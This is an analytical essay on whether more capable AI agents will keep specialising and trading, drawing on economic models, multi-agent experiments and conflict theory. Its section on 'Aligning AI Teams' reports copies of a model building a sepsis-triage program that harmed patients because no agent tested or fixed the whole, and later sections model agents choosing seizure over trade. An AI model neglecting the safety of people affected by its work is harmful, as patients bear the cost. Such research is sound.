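The best team is the one for which an extra member adds as much to the first term as to the second. If *b* is larger than *a*, this happens when

*n*ᵇ⁻ᵃ = *aAH*ᵍ / (*b*λ).

With *a* = 0.5, *b* = 1, *AH*ᵍ = 6 and λ = 1, the best team has nine members, who net 9 each, whereas a worker alone nets 5. Changing one number at a time shows how the effects of the enhancements differ.

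| Enhancement | Change in the model | Best team size (was 9) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge makes learning each task more productive | *AH*ᵍ rises from 6 to 12 | 36 |
| Agents communicate more easily or trust each other more | λ falls from 1 to 0.5 | 36 |
| Agents become harder for one another to understand | λ rises from 1 to 3 | 1 |
| Agents master any task almost at once, so extra practice adds little | *a* falls from 0.5 to 0.1 | 1 |

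If coordination takes up working time, a faster agent loses more output in each hour of meetings. Greater speed therefore raises λ as well as *A*. When both double, the best team still has nine members, although a higher *A* alone seems to favour larger teams.

Smith thought the size of the market was the main limit on specialisation. Becker and Murphy object that any large city has many pediatricians or translators with nearly the same skills, who could divide their fields further if market size were the only limit. Most pediatricians don't specialise in a single childhood disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong and would have to take the child to several doctors. Some do specialise in illnesses that need extensive knowledge to detect and treat, such as cancer and liver disease. Similarly, England had several pin factories, Smith's own example of specialisation, and they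 could have merged and divided the work more finely, but they did not.

The model's most important prediction for the argument about enhancement is that general knowledge increases specialisation. Becker and Murphy give the example of physicians. Probably no more than 15 per cent were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75 per cent in the United States by the late twentieth. Cheaper travel and communication could have caused some of that rise, since a fall in λ has the same effect in the model as a rise in *H*.

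The prediction also depends on how general and specific knowledge combine. The model multiplies them, so an agent that knows more gains more from each hour spent learning a particular task. If they add instead, a worker's productivity at a task is *H* + *dh*, where *h* is the time spent learning the task and *d* is the productivity gained per unit of that time. When *H* is large enough, the worker does better to start work without learning the task first. A team then needs more than *H*/*d* members to produce more per member than a lone agent, and coordination costs make any smaller team worse than working alone. A rise in general ability therefore leads to larger teams if it helps agents learn particular tasks, but to self-sufficiency if it makes that learning unnecessary. The history of medicine and engineering suggests that the first is true of people. Much of the dispute between the two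 sides is about whether it is also true of AI systems.

Yang and Borland (1991), in *A Microeconomic Mechanism for Economic Growth*, model how the trade-off changes over time. In Yang and Ng's account of the model, everyone starts out identical and unskilled. People produce too little to cover trading costs, so they make everything themselves. Experience gradually makes them productive enough to trade a little, which lets them concentrate on fewer goods and gain experience faster. Growth is slow while people are self-sufficient, speeds up as they specialise and slows again once they have little room to specialise further. Over the same period, each person becomes less able to survive without the others.

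Specialisation can increase gradually as trading becomes cheaper. Yang and Ng illustrate a related model with four people and four goods. When trading is very costly, each person makes all four goods. When it becomes cheaper, each makes three goods, sells one of them and buys the fourth. When it is cheap enough, each makes only one good and buys the other three.

Rising ability leads to more trade in this model because both sides become more productive, so each exchange carries more goods for the same effort. However, an AI that saves only a few joules by trading with a person may stop trading if it becomes more efficient and the person does not. The person still brings the same amount to each exchange, and the AI could now make that amount itself with less effort than trading takes.

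### What remains when learning is free

An agent that could learn any skill instantly would still need tools. If the 20 hours in the bread and shoes example go into building an oven or a workbench instead of learning a skill, the arithmetic is the same. The two agents could share the equipment and take turns, but then they would be exchanging the use of tools. This is Rae's point about idle workshops, and it applies even more strongly to a chip factory. The economist Paul Krugman used similar reasoning to show that countries can gain from trade even if they are identical. Each country makes some products on a large scale and imports the rest, and so avoids running many small plants.

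Agents with identical minds may also do different work because they are in different places. A machine at the bottom of a mine can know everything about surgery and still be of no use to a patient in the next town, because moving it takes time and energy.

Some knowledge is also tied to a place. *The Equilibrium Organization of Labor* gives the example of a building superintendent who does all the small repairs. Professionals would do each job better, but bringing in a new person for every dripping tap costs too much. For larger jobs, such as rewiring, the landlord hires an electrician. A university has enough buildings to keep specialists busy, so it employs them full time. In the paper's model, workers have to learn about local conditions before they can start at a new plant, and bargaining over each agreement is also costly. Because of this local knowledge, the superintendent specialises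 in a building rather than a trade. An agent that knew every trade would still have to learn local conditions, and might well specialise by customer or district.

Finally, an agent has limited attention. Copying a skill doesn't diminish the original, but a chip working on a lawsuit cannot read an X-ray at the same time. Even an agent with every skill has to keep track of the facts of its current case and load different ones when it switches to another. The more facts it has to load, the more it saves by staying with one client or project.

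### One agent, many copies or separate owners

Easy copying differs from easy learning because it can stop specialisation within a group from saving any learning time. Suppose 100 copies of an AI have 100 hours each, or 10,000 in total, and any copy can pass on what it learns without using any time. If the group spends 20 hours learning to bake and 20 learning to make shoes, 9,960 hours remain. The same number remain if half the copies bake and half make shoes, because the group still has to learn both skills once. Buying all its shoes from outsiders would save the group 20 hours of learning, or 0.2 per cent of its total time.

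Copies of an agent may still divide the work because they have different tools or locations, or because each has limited attention. But this does not lead them to trade with anyone else, since a group may buy nothing from outsiders even if every member is a narrow specialist. A liver cell, for example, depends on the lungs for oxygen and the gut for food, but the body as a whole is far more self-sufficient.

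*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) defines a specialised system by the number of tasks that outsiders can ask it to perform. By this definition, a company that offers one service is specialised even though it also has to do its own accounting, sales and hiring. The argument about trade depends instead on how many of the tasks a group needs are performed by outsiders.

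The economist Ronald Coase asked the same question about firms in 1937. A firm can make a component itself or buy it from a supplier. Buying brings transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a supplier, writing a contract, and checking that the supplier keeps to it. Making it brings costs of internal coordination. The firm should buy if

saving in production > transaction costs − internal coordination costs.

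The boundary of the firm falls where the two sides are equal. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite studies suggesting that companies take over their own supply chains because of missing information, transaction costs and the difficulty of specifying in advance what a supplier must deliver. Yang and Ng describe a model in which firms arise from such difficulties. Weavers need management, but a manager's effort is hard to measure, so selling management by the hour works badly. The manager instead hires the weavers, sells the cloth and keeps the profit, which pays for the management without anyone having to set a price for it.

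Better communication lowers both kinds of cost, so it does not settle whether agents will trade more or merge into larger units. Shared goals do more to favour larger units, because copies that want the same thing have no reason to shirk or to hold one another up, although messages between them can still go wrong. Becker and Murphy argue that traditional families divide labour extensively because relatives who care about each other are less inclined to shirk or to grab a larger share. If λ is 0.5 among copies and 1 in any team that includes outsiders, then with the earlier numbers the best team has 36 members, all of them copies. A group with only a few copies might still recruit outsiders, but one with at least 36 would have no reason to unless the outsiders brought something the copies lacked.

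### When enhancements differ

Most of these models assume that everyone receives the same enhancement, but people might choose different kinds. Gyngell and Easteal, in *Cognitive Diversity and Moral Enhancement*, argue that widespread enhancement could make people more different and so extend the division of labour. People already use education this way, with some training as musicians and others in formal reasoning. Improving one ability may also weaken another. People who are bad at blocking out irrelevant information tend to do well on tests of creativity, so a drug that improved concentration might make its user less creative. If air traffic controllers then chose to enhance concentration and artists chose creativity, the two groups would differ more than they do now.

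Enhancement could also make people more alike. Drugs that mimic dopamine help people with poor working memory much more than people with good working memory, which narrows the gap between them. Caffeine may widen gaps in reaction time, because genes affect how strongly people respond to it. Gyngell and Easteal call it an open question whether enhancement would make people more or less alike overall, and they examine what would follow from greater diversity.

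Gyngell and Easteal also expect diversity to have a drawback. Diverse groups can find better solutions to complex problems, because people who think differently get stuck at different points, but such groups also find it harder to communicate and stay together. In Becker and Murphy's terms, diversity raises both the return to combining specialists and the coordination cost, λ. Gyngell and Easteal propose moral enhancements, such as treatments that increase empathy, to make coordination easier.

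The argument works best for enhancements that involve a lasting choice. If a person could switch from creativity to concentration each morning, the differences between people would last only a day.

### General learners against specialists

The post *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* argues that economists apply a theory made for human limitations to advanced AI. People trade because they learn slowly, have to negotiate with each other and cannot share the contents of their minds. An AI that masters contract law could pass the relevant weights (the numbers that store what a neural network has learned) to another AI within milliseconds. On this view, it is unclear why such systems would remain separate enough to need trade.

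The post's evidence is that the same few general models are the best at nearly every task AI does well. Companies keep announcing specialised systems that beat the general models in medicine or law, but a few months later a new general model overtakes those systems. The computer scientist Rich Sutton named this pattern the "bitter lesson", meaning that methods that use more computing power eventually beat those that rely on human ingenuity.

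El-Mhamdi and colleagues discuss Stein's paradox, in which a method that pools all the data on three or more separate quantities always has a lower expected total squared error than estimating each quantity from its own data alone. The error on any single quantity may still increase, so a customer who cares about only one of them may prefer a specialist. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that the result does not account for the computation required. Pooling data also lets one malicious contributor corrupt everything the system learns.

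Commenters on the post object that a general model is the best at every job, but not at all of them at once. They argue that each job requires a different context, such as a company's internal documents or a client's wishes, so copies of one model become different workers. One commenter warns that AIs that keep learning on the job may become so different that they can no longer exchange skills easily. Another compares skills to software libraries, which programmers can copy but must then fit into their own systems, with some effort and risk.

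The post's author replies that there is little context to learn, since people become competent at most jobs within six months to three years, and part of that time goes on skills an AI would already have. This is a good answer where the only obstacle is learning time, but a weaker one where somebody owns the information. A hospital can refuse to share its records, and a company its plans, however fast an AI could read them. An AI that needs that information has to deal with whoever holds it.

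A different model leads to the opposite conclusion from the post's. Artis, Akarca and Achterberg (2026), in *The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems*, represent each agent's skills as a bell curve over a circle of possible operations and let an optimiser choose each curve's centre and width. The best systems become more and more varied, up to a limit set by the variety of the work. Artis and colleagues, who work at the computing company Callosum, apply this to economies, brains and AI hardware. But every bell curve has the same total area, so an agent can widen its range only by becoming worse at its central skill. This reasonably describes a worker with limited time or a chip with a fixed design, but it excludes the general learner described in the post, which improves at everything together.

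Hanson (1999), in *Dreams of Autarky*, gave a broader reason to doubt that advanced agents will be self-sufficient. Hanson thinks futurists are biased towards self-sufficiency because human minds evolved in small tribes that made almost everything they used. Futurists imagine space colonies that import hardly any materials, household factories that can make anything including copies of themselves, and a small research group whose self-improving technology outgrows the rest of the world. Such things may be physically possible, but there is little interest even in undersea or Antarctic colonies, which would be easier to build than space colonies. Hanson grants that progress lets a group do more on its own, but it also helps groups that trade with the rest of the world, and those groups stay far ahead.

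Hanson wrongly expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone built a single program that could pass for human in conversation. General language models came first. Yet their makers are not self-sufficient, since they depend on suppliers around the world for chips, electricity and equipment.

In Becker and Murphy's model, Hanson's reply holds only for groups too small to contain a full division of labour. When the best team has 36 members (*AH*ᵍ = 12 and λ = 1), each member nets 36. Members of a closed group of nine net only 27 each, a quarter less, while a closed group of 36 loses nothing by keeping to itself. For modern goods, a full division of labour requires an enormous group, because Becker and Murphy count every firm that contributes to a product as part of the team, and even a pencil requires many. A small tribe could not replace such a network,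 but a very large population of copies might. The copies would still need mines, power stations and chip factories, nearly all of which belong to others.

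## Whether more capable agents divide their work less

If an agent that can do every task has no reason to specialise, then people, firms and machines should divide their work less as they become more capable. Most of the evidence concerns the division of labour inside one organisation rather than trade. A person who stops relying on colleagues may start relying on an outside supplier, so teamwork can decrease while trade increases.

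### People working with AI

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI can stand in for a colleague. The experiment ran from May to July 2024 at Procter & Gamble, a maker of household goods. The published version covers 791 staff, who each spent a day on a real product problem from their own business unit. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs of one research and development (R&D) specialist and one commercial specialist. About half of the individuals and half of the pairs had a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Experts then scored the proposals without knowing who had used the chatbot.

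| | Quality (standard deviations above one person without AI) | Proposals in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| **One person without AI** | 0 | 5.8% |
| **Pair without AI** | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| **One person with AI** | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| **Pair with AI** | 0.39 | 15.0% |

Without AI, a partner raised the quality of a proposal by 0.24 standard deviations, or about 6 per cent. With AI, a partner added only 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. R&D staff who worked alone without AI tended to propose technical ideas, while commercial staff tended to propose marketing ones. This difference disappeared among those who worked alone with AI, without any loss of quality.

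So AI weakened the reason for dividing this kind of work between people, at least on average. A partner may still matter when only the best ideas count. Pairs with AI reached the top tenth about twice as often as individuals with AI, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People without AI also judged their own work better. Pairs without AI picked the best of their five initial ideas about half the time, compared with roughly 37 per cent for people who used AI.

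If anything, the experiment shows more trade between separate owners, not less, because an employee who consults GPT-4 instead of a colleague replaces help from inside the company with a service the company buys. The participants were also mostly strangers who met online for a day, and GPT-4 is far weaker than the models of late 2026, which might replace more of what a colleague does.

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment with 388 employees of a large retailer, who all had the same AI tool. Pairs who had to follow a set procedure for using it together produced far fewer documents, and worse ones, than employees who used it as they liked. This suggests that a badly chosen way of working together can do more harm than good. But because everyone had AI, the comparison cannot show whether AI made partners less useful, so it is not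 evidence that AI reduces the division of labour or trade.

The share of scientific papers with a single author had been falling for decades when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Return of the solo author*, Matsui (2026) found that the decline then slowed or reversed in 23 of 26 fields, though the share began to rise in only 11. The yearly trend shifted upwards by about 1.7 percentage points in mathematics, psychology and computer science. It hardly moved in chemistry or physics, where research depends on laboratories and large instruments. The change also appears among researchers who had previously published only with co-authors.

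AI may not be the cause. The pandemic's large collaborations were ending at about the same time, and some of the new papers may come from businesses that mass-produce them. Single-author papers also remain a small minority. If Matsui's reading is right, this is modest evidence of less division of labour and of less exchange between separate people, since coauthors contribute work in return for a share of the credit.

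These researchers still specialised by topic. Those who published alone after 2022 did more of the steps in each paper themselves, but their papers covered a 23 per cent narrower range of topics than the papers of those who published with others.

### One AI agent or a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and single agents and teams had the same tools and similar amounts of computing. The table shows average success rates on six sets of tasks, using the best of the four team structures for each set.

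| Task | One agent | Best team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial analysis** | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| **Web research** | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% |
| **Office tasks** | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% |
| **Command-line tasks** | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% |
| **Software repair** | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% |
| **Planning in a crafting game** | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% |

Teams did well at work that splits into separate parts. In financial analysis, one agent could read regulatory news while others went through company filings and studied operations. Work in the crafting game doesn't split this way. A single agent makes an item in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting the item. A team gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent could already see the inventory.

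Kim and colleagues also propose a rule about ability, which bears more directly on the premise. In their statistical model, the effect of adding agents depends on *P*, the success rate of a single agent, measured in standard deviations from its average:

effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236*P*.

The effect reaches zero when *P* is about 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of roughly 45 per cent. Above that level, extra agents should do more harm than good. Office tasks are an exception in the table, because the best team still helped even though single agents already succeeded 63 per cent of the time. In a further check, the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 pairings of a model with a set of tasks.

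The threshold is uncertain. The true value behind the estimate of 0.040 could easily be zero or negative. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) points out that the estimate of 0.236 loses its statistical significance after a correction for the small number of task sets. The result that survives the correction is that systems score higher on tasks where single agents score higher, which does not show how much a team adds.

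A high success rate also leaves little room for improvement. If one agent solves 90 per cent of a set of problems, a team can add at most 10 percentage points. More capable models therefore benefit less from partners on any fixed set of tasks, but people tend to give them harder tasks, where a team may help again.

Yang and Shi tested the rule in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They compared one agent with a team of three: a planner who talked to the customer, an agent who handled the database and an adviser on company policy. The study covered six models and about 7,950 conversations. In the main analysis, of four of those models, the team's success rate was on average 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The team also did worse, by 13 and 22 points, in the two cases where the rule predicted that it would do better. Without a limit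 on computing, the team at best matched the single agent, and when it did, it used 5.5 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

Poor design explains part of this failure. The planner could not see the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and when ordered to change records, the database agent followed the order exactly only about a quarter of the time. The results also leave open whether better models gain less from teamwork, because the estimate is compatible with either a steep decline or a moderate increase in that gain. They show that dividing a conversation between agents greatly reduces performance, but they do not show that more capable agents divide their work less.

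Other comparisons suggest that an agent needs some ability to be a useful partner, but that more capable agents may need partners less. *MECoBench* (2026) tests models that see and act in simulated physical environments. Models that performed well alone also tended to perform well on tasks that required two agents. When a second agent was optional, adding one helped most models, especially weak and middling ones. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which examines teams built from a single model, lists the model's capability as a prerequisite for such teams.

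The best team size may also change with ability. Kim and colleagues tried teams of up to nine agents with two Google models. The weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven agents, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer when the agents debated as equals. This is direct evidence that more capable agents divide their work less, but it comes from only two models. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight members.

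Such teams stay small because coordination takes more reasoning as a team grows. Kim and colleagues counted 7 rounds of reasoning for a single agent, and they predict from a fitted curve that a team of six would need 69 and a team of ten 157. The predicted number of rounds per agent therefore more than doubles between one agent and ten.

None of these comparisons can show less trade between separate owners, because one operator controls every agent in the team.

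### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest known team of agents used one of the strongest models. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents found the solution after 88 hours. The agents ran on an internal model considerably more capable than GPT-6 Astra, then the company's best public model. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. It encouraged them to try different approaches, and later used its coding tool, Codex, to pass the most useful ideas between groups.

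The work on this problem took about 130 billion tokens and cost "millions of dollars", according to company executives quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). A single agent writing 100 tokens a second would need 41 years to produce that many, however capable it was. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens, so they mostly worked separately and avoided much of the coordination that slows small teams down.

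OpenAI did not report how a smaller team would have done on the same problem. Nearly 100 agents needed only about 50 hours for a related problem about fluids without viscosity, and some of the 10,000 may have added little. Still, greater ability went along with more division of labour here, since OpenAI used its better model to attempt a much harder task. Trade in labour did not increase, because the agents all belonged to one company.

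Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that copies of a model can neglect shared responsibilities, even though they have the same goals and so should have no reason to shirk. The researchers asked five Anthropic models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient on average, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 a patient, even if the program never treats anyone by mistake.

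A single agent therefore had to choose between safety and cost. In the team version, a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a different agent. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the two weakest models.

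Much of the difference arose because nobody took charge of the whole program. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it would harm patients or to fix it when they did notice. These three differences statistically account for 84 per cent of the gap. Asking the agents to review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with an additional specialist, a safety lead who had the authority to change any part of the program.

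The harm from dividing the work did not always increase with a model's capability. When Srinivasan and colleagues asked for a program to recommend news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. The experiments measure how safely agents work in a team, not how often they choose to form one, so they don't show that more capable agents divide labour or trade less. They show that coordination among copies has drawbacks even when the copies have identical goals.

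### Leaving easier work to weaker models

The theory of comparative advantage predicts that a stronger model will leave some work to a weaker one when the stronger model's time is scarce. Suppose that a strong model can solve 90 per cent of easy problems and 60 per cent of hard ones, while a weak model can solve 88 and 20 per cent. There are 100 problems of each kind, and each model has time for 100. Together they solve 148 problems if the strong model takes the hard ones and the weak model takes the easy ones, but only 110 if they swap.

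Users seem to make similar choices. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, paying users chose Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, for 55 per cent of coding tasks but only 45 per cent of educational ones. Customers who connect their own software to the models, and so usually pay by the token, responded about twice as strongly to task complexity. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) reports that people use more tokens for more valuable work.

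OpenAI also used a weaker model for part of its work on the Navier–Stokes proof. A stronger internal model found the proof, and GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. OpenAI didn't say why it used Astra, which may have been cheaper or better suited to this work.

These examples show that stronger models have not ended the division of labour. They are consistent with comparative advantage, but habit or a default setting could explain some of the users' choices. They also involve models from a single company, which does not have to trade with anyone to get the weak model's work.

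Markets where developers compete provide more direct evidence about trade. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that no model was best for every use and that some applications needed much more intelligence than others. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that applications on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, commonly used several models at once. This suggests that customers still buy from several specialised suppliers. But OpenRouter attracts customers who want a choice, and Demirer and colleagues found that most firms relied mainly on one model. More firms had begun to use several, though this may reflect experimentation more than a lasting need for different suppliers. The market evidence therefore shows no decline in trade between owners, but only limited specialisation among the models they sell.

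Combining strong and weak models in one team has had mixed results. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* that teams of small models could outperform much larger single models on tasks that required many tools. Small specialists can therefore compete with a large generalist, but this does not show that the generalist would gain by joining them. Kim and colleagues tested mixed teams on web research. When one agent directed the others, mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams of only strong models. When the agents worked as equals, mixed teams scored 2 points higher, mostly because of the stronger members. A weaker partner helps only if it takes over work that the stronger one has no time for, and it can do harm if the stronger one has to depend on its answers.

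### Trade between similar countries

Countries are separate owners, and those with highly skilled workers trade heavily with each other, much of it in similar goods. Germany and France, for example, sell each other cars. Differences in opportunity cost explain this trade poorly, because the two countries have similar workers and technology. Krugman's 1979 model of trade between identical countries explains it by the fixed cost of starting to make each product.

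Suppose two identical countries have 120 workers each. Every product needs 10 workers to set up production and one more for each unit. Without trade, each country can make 10 units of each of six products, using 20 workers per product. If they trade, each can instead make 20 units of each of four products, using 30 workers per product, and export half of the units. Each country then has 10 units of each of eight products, a third more products than without trade.

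If workers in both countries become twice as productive at everything, including set-up, trade still increases variety by a third. But if set-up takes one worker instead of 10 and nothing else changes, trade increases variety by only about 5 per cent. Greater general ability therefore leaves this reason for trade intact, but being able to start making new things with fewer workers removes most of it.

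Economists measure such two-way trade with the Grubel–Lloyd index. For an industry with exports *X* and imports *M*, the index is

1 − |*X* − *M*| / (*X* + *M*).

A country that exports $60 billion worth of cars and imports $40 billion worth scores 0.8. A country that only exports cars, or only imports them, scores zero. High scores are typical of trade between rich industrial countries, while rich and poor countries more often trade one kind of good for another.

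Trade between rich countries is the best evidence that highly capable agents with different owners keep dividing their work and trading. It does not isolate the effect of skill, because rich countries also have low trade barriers, good transport and customers who will pay for variety. Unlike AI systems, their workers cannot copy themselves, and developing a new car model still takes them years and a great deal of money. An economy of AI systems that could design and build any product at little fixed cost would have much less reason to import.

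## How agents choose between producing and seizing

German and French carmakers can rely on courts and police to protect what they own. Without that protection, an agent has to decide how to divide its effort between producing things and either taking them from others or guarding its own. The economist Trygve Haavelmo modelled this choice in 1954, but his model had almost no influence. Jack Hirshleifer revived the idea in the 1980s, and Stergios Skaperdas developed a more general model in 1992. Garfinkel and Skaperdas set out what is now the standard version in *Economics of Conflict* (2007).

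In this model an agent can divide its effort between production and arming in any proportion, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each agent can only choose between trading and taking. An agent's arms serve for both attack and defence.

### How arming determines shares

Two agents put amounts *G*₁ and *G*₂ into arming. Agent 1's share of whatever they are fighting over is

*p*₁ = *G*₁ᵐ / (*G*₁ᵐ + *G*₂ᵐ),

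and agent 2 gets the rest, *p*₂. Economists call this a contest function. The exponent *m* is the decisiveness of arming. If agent 1 arms twice as heavily as agent 2, it gets 59 per cent when *m* is 0.5, 67 per cent when *m* is 1 and 89 per cent when *m* is 3. The share can also stand for the chance of winning everything, which amounts to the same thing for an agent that cares only about its average payoff. In 2007 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate such a function from data, so the values of *m* used here are only illustrations.

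Each agent starts with an amount *R* of a resource, such as labour and land combined. One unit of it makes either one unit of arms or β units of goods, so β measures the agent's productivity. The agents then fight over all the goods that either of them has made. Total output is

*B* = β₁(*R*₁ − *G*₁) + β₂(*R*₂ − *G*₂),

and each agent chooses its arming to make its own share of *B* as large as possible, given what the other does. One more unit of arms increases the agent's share but leaves fewer goods to divide. These two effects balance when

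β₁*G*₁ = *mp*₂*B* and β₂*G*₂ = *mp*₁*B*.

The left-hand side of each equation is the quantity of goods that an agent gives up to arm. When *m* is 1, this equals the quantity its opponent ends up with.

If the two agents are identical, each gets half of the output, and the equations give

*G* = *sR*, where *s* = *m*/(*m* + 1).

With *m* = 1, each agent spends half of its resource on arming. If each has 100 units and can make one good from each unit, each spends 50 units on arms, produces 50 goods and ends up with 50 of the 100 goods produced. With *m* = 3, each spends 75 units on arms and ends up with only 25 goods. Each would get 100 goods if neither armed, but that is not an equilibrium, because an agent with even the smallest quantity of arms could take everything from an unarmed opponent.

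If both agents become twice as productive, they still arm with 50 units each. There are twice as many goods to fight over, but each unit of arms also requires giving up twice as many goods. In this model, raising everyone's productivity equally makes the agents richer but no more or less peaceful.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that when two identical agents instead fight over something that already exists, such as an oil field, each will spend *m*/4 of its value on arming. With *m* = 1, each spends 50 on a prize worth 200 and 100 on a prize worth 400, because a more valuable prize doesn't make arms more expensive. The forecast that AGI will encourage conquest by making land and minerals valuable relative to labour relies on the same mechanism.

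Some evidence outside the model supports this. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2026) cites a study of Colombia by Dube and Vargas, who found that a 137 per cent rise in oil prices between 1998 and 2005 increased paramilitary attacks by an additional 14 per cent in the average oil-producing municipality. It also cites another study's estimate that rising mineral prices account for 14 to 24 per cent of the average violence in African countries from 1997 to 2010.

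### Why the better producer gets less

Now let agent 1 be four times as productive as agent 2. Both still have 100 units of the resource, and *m* is 1. In general, the agents' arming and shares satisfy

*G*₂/*G*₁ = (β₁/β₂)¹⁻ˢ and *p*₁/*p*₂ = (β₂/β₁)ˢ.

Here *s* is one half, so agent 2 arms twice as heavily as agent 1 and gets twice as much.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Units spent on arming** | 41.7 | 83.3 | 125 |
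| **Goods produced** | 233.3 | 16.7 | 250 |
| **Goods received** | 83.3 | 166.7 | 250 |
| **Goods each would have with secure property and no arming** | 400 | 100 | 500 |

Agent 1 makes 93 per cent of the goods and keeps a third of them. It could arm as heavily as agent 2, but it would give up four goods for each unit of arms, whereas agent 2 gives up only one. Agent 2 therefore has a comparative advantage in fighting, even though the two are equally good at it. As in Ricardo's theory, comparative advantage determines who does what, but here one of the two activities is seizing the other agent's goods.

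The more capable agent spends more of its effort on production and the less capable agent lives mainly by taking, which is the reverse of what the argument from self-sufficiency to seizure predicts. Agent 1 gains from its higher productivity, since it would get only 50 goods if it were no more productive than agent 2. But agent 2 gains far more, going from 50 goods to 167 though its own abilities are no better.

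Skaperdas and Vaidya use a similar model to question the common assumption that people's incomes reflect their productivity. In their example, one person can supply fish and the other the same quantity of corn, and both want some of each. If property is secure and both value an extra fish more than an extra measure of corn, the person with the fish earns more in a competitive market. If they can fight over the whole stock, the person with the fish ends up with less, because they give up more by spending time on arming.

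Skaperdas and Vaidya point out that for most of history, knights and lords lived better than the peasants who fed them. This fits the model, although it doesn't show that the lords took up fighting because they would have made poor farmers. Skaperdas and Vaidya describe the inverse relationship between productivity and pay as a tendency, and accept that a well-paid person may also be the better producer.

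They also cite a 2005 paper by Francisco Gonzalez, who showed that agents may reject a better technology even if it is free, because being more productive puts them at a disadvantage in conflict. Their historical example is the water mill, which the Romans had by the first century AD but was not in general use until the eleventh. The delay alone does not show that fear of predation caused it. In the example above, agent 1 would be worse off refusing the better technology, because it gets 83 goods with it and 50 without it. Any reason to refuse must come from something this simple model leaves out.

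### The paradox of power

Agents can also differ in how much they own. Suppose they are equally productive, but agent 1 has 140 units of the resource and agent 2 has 60. With *m* = 1, each puts 50 units into arms, which is half of the average holding. The richer agent has 90 units left for production and the poorer one has 10, but because they are equally well armed, they get 50 goods each.

*The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) gave this tendency its name. Poorer or smaller contenders often improve their position relative to stronger ones through conflict, contrary to what people might expect, because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. In the example, the poorer agent spends 83 per cent of its resource on arming and the richer one 36 per cent. Taking from a large output is worth more to the poorer agent than adding a little to it. Hirshleifer thought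 this also helps to explain why political struggles lead to redistribution from rich to poor.

Full equality lasts only while the poorer agent has enough resources to match the richer one's arming. With *m* = 1, it needs at least a third of the richer agent's resources. If agent 1 has 180 units and agent 2 has 20, agent 2 puts all 20 into arming, and agent 1 needs only about 43 to take 68 per cent of the output. Agent 2 still gets almost a third of the output, though it started with a tenth of the resources. Hirshleifer called complete equalisation the strong form of the paradox and a narrowing of the gap the weak form.

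Greater decisiveness favours the richer agent. As *m* rises, both agents want to arm more heavily, so the poorer one runs out of resources sooner. When they start with 140 and 60 units, the richer agent's share rises from 50 per cent with *m* = 1 to 64 per cent with *m* = 3 and 76 per cent with *m* = 5. Its share first exceeds the 70 per cent of resources it started with somewhere between *m* = 3 and *m* = 5. This agrees with Hirshleifer's finding that the richer side gains relative to the poorer only when conflict is decisive enough.

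The equal split also depends on the agents' goods being perfect substitutes and on the agents being indifferent to risk. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that if either assumption fails, the agent with more resources is more likely to win.

### When enhancement also improves fighting

So far, the more capable agent has been better only at production. An agent that is better at every task would presumably also be better at making and using weapons. Contest functions can allow for this. Skaperdas and Vaidya give each side a weight, so one can have an edge in military technology or geography even when both spend the same amount on arming.

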